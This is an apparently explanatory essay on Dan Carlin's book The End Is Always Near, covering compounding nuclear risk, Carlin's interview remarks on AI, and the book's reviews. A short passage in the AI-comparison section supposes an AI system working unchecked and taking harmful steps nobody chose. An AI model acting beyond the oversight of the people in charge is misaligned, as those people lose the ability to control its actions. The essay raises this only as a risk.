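When Fridman asked why we haven't destroyed ourselves yet, Carlin quoted Russell from memory as saying that it is unreasonable to expect a man to walk a tightrope for fifty years. In the version usually attributed to Russell, a tightrope walker can be trusted to stay up for ten minutes, but nobody should count on him lasting two hundred years without a fall. The difference matters because nuclear weapons had existed for fifty years by 1995 but won't reach two hundred until 2145. Carlin made the same point when he compared the nuclear age so far to one good year in the life of a 150-year-old.

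The argument is about how small risks add up over time. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%, the chance of getting through one year without one is 0.99, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one nuclear war is therefore about 39% over fifty years and 63% over a century, and it keeps climbing toward certainty. (These numbers are illustrations, not Carlin's estimates.)

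But if the annual risk is 1% for the first decade and then halves every decade, the total risk never gets much above 18%. The last row of the table accounts for Carlin's question about the next weapon by assuming that a new invention returns the annual risk to 1% every fifty years.

| How the annual risk behaves | Chance of war within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
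| Stays at 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Halves every decade but returns to 1% every 50 years | 18% | 32% | 54% |

Whether humanity repeats the old pattern or escapes it, the two outcomes Carlin considers, therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling. A constant risk, however low, eventually leads to disaster. Getting better at handling one weapon also isn't enough if new ones keep arriving.

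The record so far rules out the gloomiest forecasts of nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Wang, in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture, which remarked that more than four such decades had passed without one. If the annual risk had been 5% since 1945, the chance of avoiding nuclear war until now would be under 2%. But at 1% it would be about 44%, so we can't tell from eighty-one years without nuclear war whether the annual risk is 1% or much smaller.

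Actual risk is also uneven over time. If Kennedy's lower estimate of a one-in-three chance of war was right, and if that war would have gone nuclear, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis carried as much danger as a constant annual risk of half a percent since 1945.

There are reasons to think the risk has fallen. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis and later cut their arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to a small fraction of that, though the cuts probably did more to limit the damage from a war than to make one less likely. Ross writes in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and the End of War?* that some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, took the long absence of great-power war as a sign that nobody could seriously contemplate all-out war any more. Krepon is more guarded in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, writing that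 we have learned to live with the bomb "without domesticating it".

Carlin suspects that conditions are getting less favorable. He said in 2024 that the era of two superpowers was temporary and that the world was going back to normal, by which he meant having four to six major powers, as it did before each world war. More powers means more pairs of rivals that can misread each other, since two states form only one pair and six form fifteen.

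### What Carlin has said about AI

Artificial intelligence isn't one of the book's main subjects. Carlin doesn't mention it in any chapter title or in the preface, where he lists pandemics, nuclear war and environmental disaster among modern dangers. His views on AI come from interviews.

In 2020, Fridman asked Carlin to bet on how civilization would destroy itself, and offered nuclear weapons, ordinary war, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology, AI or something nobody expects. Carlin instead picked damage to the environment. He thought "climate change" was too narrow a name for it and said to "just look at the trash."

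Carlin chose the environment because protecting it requires many people to cooperate, whereas one leader can avert a war, as he thinks Kennedy did. It is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all made a sacrifice but each has a reason not to. Carlin guessed that about 85 percent of people would have to agree, and said Americans can't fix the problem alone if China carries on as before. He doubted that so many would agree unless the danger were as obvious as the planet Krypton about to explode, which slow damage never is. He also thought self-interest was a bigger obstacle than evil, since a coal miner who hears that coal is hurting the earth still has a family to feed.

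Fridman hoped that charismatic leaders would appear when the world needed them. Carlin replied that such a leader might just as easily blame the Jews.

Carlin's hopeful example was Tesla, the electric-car company. It fits his analysis because someone who buys an electric car for its acceleration isn't making a sacrifice, so nobody has to persuade 85 percent of humanity to be good. The eradication of smallpox, a disease his book discusses, is another example. By his figures, smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. It was gone by 1980, after a campaign that both superpowers supported during the Cold War. Vaccination was cheap, and every country gained from it. Carlin's pessimism therefore applies best to problems where doing the right thing requires a large sacrifice.

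Carlin's contrast between war and the environment is too sharp, however, because disarmament is also a collective action problem. Each state would be safer if all gave up their weapons, but each has reason to fear being the only one that does. A president can decide not to fight this week, but he can't abolish other countries' missiles. Kennedy got through the Cuban Missile Crisis, but permanently lowering the annual risk of nuclear war takes the kind of cooperation that Carlin despairs of.

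His answer to Fridman is also weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is, because he was picking a favorite, two years before ChatGPT was released.

By 2024 Carlin was talking about AI as part of warfare. In *Hardcore History's Dan Carlin*, the longer version of his Reason interview with Gillespie, he mentioned a newspaper article about drone swarms that future AI might coordinate. Drones had already sunk ships in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If swarms made a $13 billion aircraft carrier too vulnerable to use, he said, a country whose power rests on carriers would be in trouble, and the effects would reach well beyond the military. Such swarms are one possible answer to his question about the "next weapon." He was discussing AI as something armies use rather than systems that escape human control.

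In the same interview, Carlin put the odds at "maybe" 70/30 against today's good times continuing, then added that people have made money in Vegas with worse odds. He was talking about change in general, so this isn't a forecast about AI.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Others have compared AI with nuclear weapons more directly. WIRED's *AI Won’t Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)* reported that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement saying society should take the threat from AI as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics. Applying Carlin's argument to AI goes beyond these interviews, and some parts of it fit AI better than others.

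The argument about rivalry applies well to AI. The Americans built the hydrogen bomb partly because they feared the Soviets would, and AI developers and governments give the same reason for not slowing down. The worry about successive inventions applies even better. The first hydrogen bomb test came seven years after Hiroshima, while AI companies now release stronger models every few months, and a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next. In the table, a new weapon resets the risk every fifty years. If something reset it every ten years, the risk would never fall, and the last row would be the same as the first.

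The story of the bombers may also be relevant to AI. A company might let an AI system suggest code, then run it, then work overnight unchecked. Each step looks small beside the one before, and it takes some effort to compare the latest with what the company would have accepted at the start.

A state would lose far more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up a warhead, because AI is also useful in medicine, science and ordinary office work. But customers want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work can pay for itself, as the electric car did. Customer demand probably won't pay for precautions against rare disasters that mostly hurt other people.

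Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning, but private companies build most advanced AI, and they answer to investors as well as to the law. There may be no one in Kennedy's position who can call a halt. Arms inspectors also had an easier job, because making bomb material takes large plants, while anyone who gets hold of a finished AI model can copy it like any other file. But training the most advanced models still takes huge data centers, which are hard to hide.

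Diplomacy between the United States and China is one way to test Carlin's doubts about collective action, though he has not applied his argument to it himself. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Carlin's example of the coal miner suggests that this was easy to agree on because neither country had to give anything up. Still, two governments and a handful of companies are a much smaller group than 85 percent of humanity, and the United States and the Soviet Union did eventually sign treaties that required them to give up missiles.

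The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on autonomy. A bomb does nothing until a person decides to use it, and Carlin's most hopeful story is about a person who decided not to. An autonomous AI system can take a harmful step that nobody chose, perhaps before anyone in charge knows a decision is needed. The closer parallel from 1962 is the submarine with the nuclear torpedo, whose crew could have started a war while both leaders were trying to avoid one.

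## How did reviewers and readers receive the book?

*The End Is Always Near* received few professional reviews, most of them favorable. The Associated Press, Big Think and a Pennsylvania public radio station reviewed it positively, while the digital weekly Air Mail reviewed it negatively. Most readers who rated it on Goodreads liked it too, but those who didn't raised problems that the favorable reviews didn't mention.

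Kirkus and Publishers Weekly, which review many American books before publication, don't appear to have covered the book. Major newspapers don't appear to have covered it either, apart from any that ran the Associated Press review. Library Journal listed it in an April 2019 alert about forthcoming titles, according to a library's catalog record, but an alert isn't a review. No academic historian seems to have reviewed it. This is the most serious gap because Carlin relies on historians' work, and the press largely didn't address the objections specialists might raise to how he uses it.

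### The press

The Associated Press (2019) published its unsigned review on October 28, the day before the book came out. iNFOnews also ran it as *Barbarians and nuclear bombs; Carlin explores catastrophes*. The reviewer found the book "pretty much like a print version of his podcast" and meant this as a compliment. Both featured Carlin's love of military history, his digressions and his odd comparisons, such as using Thanos, the villain of the *Avengers* films, to make a point about the Spanish flu. The reviewer thought Carlin was at his best when showing how "culturally alien" past people were, despite sharing our biology.

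This short review lists Carlin's questions, but the reviewer doesn't assess whether he makes progress on them. COVID-19 later undercut the reviewer's suggestion that readers might feel relieved to live without the looming threat of plague, though the reviewer did end by warning them not to get cocky.

Air Mail's review of November 30, 2019 was much more critical. The reviewer granted that Carlin's sweeping, gory and enthusiastic style works well in audio, but thought it worked less well in a book, where readers have time to stop and think. The reviewer cited a sentence in which Carlin observes that past societies had very different ideas about sex between adults and children, and wondered where the argument was going. The reviewer also thought the questions behind the first two chapters, on toughness and childhood trauma, were too broad to ask meaningfully, let alone answer, and that a smaller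 subject might have produced deeper answers. Instead, the reviewer wrote, Carlin roams through history "with the wowed air of a college freshman who's just discovered cultural relativism."

Big Think's writer, who interviewed Carlin, wanted the book taught in history classes nationwide. He told readers not to expect conclusions, since Carlin offers "process, not solutions", and he found this refreshing at a time when people react to headlines without reading further. He was openly a fan. The interview transcript ran to more than 12,000 words, over twice his usual length, and he wrote "That's why we love him." He also said the book offers insights into how to avoid the mistakes of the past, which seems to conflict with his warning not to expect conclusions.

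Clemens reviewed the book for the radio station WPSU on August 6, 2020, during the pandemic. He praised its insight and said its humor made it less grim than it could have been. He also liked the larger question raised by the chapters on bombing, which is whether people have become more moral over time. His main reason for reading it during a pandemic was that things could be, and often have been, quite a bit worse. This reading is consoling, but the book's preface warns against complacency.

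### Endorsements, sales and ratings

The endorsements on a bookseller's page for the book include praise from Mike Duncan, who also hosts history podcasts, and the essayist Chuck Klosterman. Publishers collect endorsements to help sell books, so these aren't independent reviews. Duncan admired Carlin's "vivid detail and intuitive empathy". Klosterman called the book fun, "an apocalyptic discotheque", and recommended it to anyone who thinks the world is doomed, as a reminder that it has always seemed doomed. If it has always seemed that way, that is one more reason to doubt Carlin's guess about what people in the past expected.

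The same page lists quotations from the *Los Angeles Times*, AV Club, *Time* and *Slate* as praise for the book, but they appear to be about Carlin or his podcast. The *Slate* quotation, for example, describes him walking listeners through the German invasion of the Soviet Union.

The page also calls the book a New York Times bestseller, but it wasn't among the fifteen titles in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2019) for November 17, which used sales from the week of publication. It wasn't on the November 24 list either. The newspaper compiles several lists, including one for audiobooks, so the label may refer to another of them.

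The audiobook, which Carlin read himself, sold well early on. It was eighth in nonfiction in Associated Press' *Audible.com best-sellers for week ending November 1* (2019), though that week included only the book's first four days on sale. It was also tenth among all audiobooks in Publishers Weekly's *Apple Books US Bestseller List* (2019) for November 3. These early sales make sense because Carlin's audience was already used to listening to him for hours.

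By March 2026 the book had 13,994 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 3.88 out of 5. Goodreads pools ratings across editions, so the same ratings appear on the page for the Greek translation, *Το τέλος είναι πάντα κοντά*. About 69 percent of raters gave the book four or five stars, and fewer than 6 percent gave it one or two. Only about one rater in ten also wrote a review, so the reviews are useful for learning what people complained about but don't reliably indicate how many readers agreed.

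### Old episodes and too many footnotes

Fans of the podcast most often complained that they had heard it all before. On Goodreads, a longtime listener named Thomas noticed that every chapter reworks an old episode, but he didn't mind. Another, James, objected, calling the book "all retreads from his podcast, but with less depth", with stories that would have filled three or four hours cut to about a quarter of that. A third listener, Charlie, thought the book went into more detail than the podcast.

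James and Charlie could both be right, because the episodes grew much longer over the years. According to Big Think, the first lasted sixteen minutes and a later one four and a half hours. A chapter based on an early episode can add to it, but the chapter on nuclear weapons can't include everything from the six-hour "Destroyer of Worlds".

Carlin has always been open about where the book came from, and he told Big Think that he had a lot of material that never made it into the shows. That is a good enough answer for newcomers. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had heard only a few episodes, wrote on Goodreads that much of the book was new to him. It is a weaker answer for regular listeners, who could reasonably expect a book to offer something the podcast doesn't. James had hoped for more rigorous sourcing or a tighter connection between the stories.

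People who mentioned the footnotes found them more annoying than the recycled material. The Associated Press joked that the book might set a record for footnotes in a non-academic title. Richard Archambault, who gave it two stars on Goodreads, complained of two or three footnotes per page and quoted one in which Carlin asks whether war is hardwired into us, then says only that people are still studying and debating this. Another reader took off a star because the notes sometimes filled half the page. He said most of them were digressions that Carlin could have worked into the text.

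Carlin defends his wandering by saying that he isn't a historian and is therefore free "to roam intellectual spaces" that academics avoid, as Air Mail quotes him. That justifies covering both Sparta and Hiroshima in one book, but not interrupting a page to report that scholars are still debating something. Digressions are also easier to tolerate in a podcast, where the speaker decides when to leave the main story and when to come back, than in footnotes, which leave that decision to the reader several times a page.

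Air Mail's point about audio is partly a criticism of the argument. If a claim seems fine at listening speed but doubtful on reflection, reading it aloud hasn't improved it. But Carlin often imagines how an event felt to the people in it, and a good voice helps with that.

### Questions too big to answer

Carlin concedes much of this criticism in advance. Air Mail notes his admission that his questions are prone to bias and impossible to quantify. That doesn't solve the problem, and in some cases he could have asked a narrower question. Nobody can say what childhood trauma does to "a society", but researchers have followed people born around the time of the Dutch famine of 1944–45 for decades and found lasting effects on their health. Such findings wouldn't explain a country's foreign policy, but they would have given the chapter some evidence.

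The objection is much weaker against the rest of the book. It is hard to tell whether foreign raiders or local rebels burned a particular town, but archaeologists know what sort of evidence would help. Alex Sarll, who reviewed an advance copy on Goodreads in August 2019, nearly gave up during the first two chapters and then found the third, on the Bronze Age, "really quite good". He suspected that Carlin needs a specific starting point instead of a vague theme like toughness. Karpathy also singled out the treatment of children as a tangent and asked what its point was. Carlin explained in an interview that these chapters establish how people might respond to the disasters that follow. That explanation is sensible, but readers who had only the book could easily miss the connection.

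Readers disagreed about the book's lack of a conclusion. A Goodreads reader named David wrote, "The author argues no point, makes no conclusions," and called the book totally pointless. Another reader, Jim, gave it five stars for much the same quality, saying that Carlin "just likes the questions" and that the open-endedness made them interesting.

Carlin has described the book as one of questions without answers, so David was asking for something Carlin never meant to provide. The publisher may have encouraged David to expect it. In its catalog description of an edition with a different subtitle, HarperCollins promises "rigorous history" and says the book weighs what is likely to become of our world. One disappointed reader had expected the book to be far more specific about the odds.

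Carlin's defense that he offers "process, not solutions" is fair if readers learn how to think through a problem. They do in the Bronze Age chapter, where, as Clemens noticed, Carlin keeps asking how we know what we think we know. The book helps them less with its main question, whether past collapses are a guide to our own future. Karpathy thought the premise was excellent but said the book only half delivers what he wanted, which was more cases of powerful empires falling unexpectedly, an analysis of why they fell, and a judgment on whether the same causes apply today. Carlin's defense is a good reply to readers who wanted a prediction, but not to Karpathy, because Carlin could have done the rest without pretending to know the future.

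### Slant and omissions

A few readers made complaints that the press didn't. In January 2020 the blogger Nathan Albright objected to what he saw as Carlin's left-leaning worldview, including a belief in "climate panics" that only a paternalistic government could solve. He also accused Carlin of looking down on the past, especially on how parents disciplined their children.

The second charge doesn't fit what Carlin says elsewhere. He told Big Think that people in the past couldn't have lived up to our standards because they had no idea what those standards would be. He said that in a hundred years, eating meat or driving a car might get your statue pulled down. Albright also wrote that Carlin believes this time will be different, but Carlin treats that as only one of two possibilities.

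Albright had a stronger case about the collapses the book leaves out. He wanted it to cover those that Western involvement caused in the Americas, and the abandonment of Great Zimbabwe, a medieval city in southern Africa. Bryan Glosemeyer wrote on Goodreads that he enjoyed the book but also found it too Western, and that the Soviet half of the Cold War story was severely lacking. The Soviet gap weakens the argument more than the missing collapses do, because whether a near miss becomes a war depends on what both sides believe. Sarll was surprised that the book doesn't mention Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack.

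Some of these gaps exist because the book grew out of old podcast episodes, but they are still a flaw in a book about whether *our* civilization will last, since Carlin means a global one.

### Reviewers on AI and new technology

None of the four professional reviewers discussed AI. When they discussed technology, they wrote mainly about nuclear weapons, although Big Think's writer also asked Carlin how future historians would cope with the misinformation on Twitter. Carlin replied that historians used to look for one needle in one haystack and will now face a million of each, so more of their work will be filtering.

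Of the more prominent Goodreads reviews, Ryan Boissonneault's came closest to discussing new technology. He thought the most important question Carlin raises at the end might be whether to de-modernize the world to prevent environmental disaster, when the societies creating the greatest dangers may also be the most likely to cure the next pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Karpathy, who was running Tesla's AI work at the time, asked how optimistic we should be about avoiding the fate of earlier civilizations, but he didn't mention AI either.
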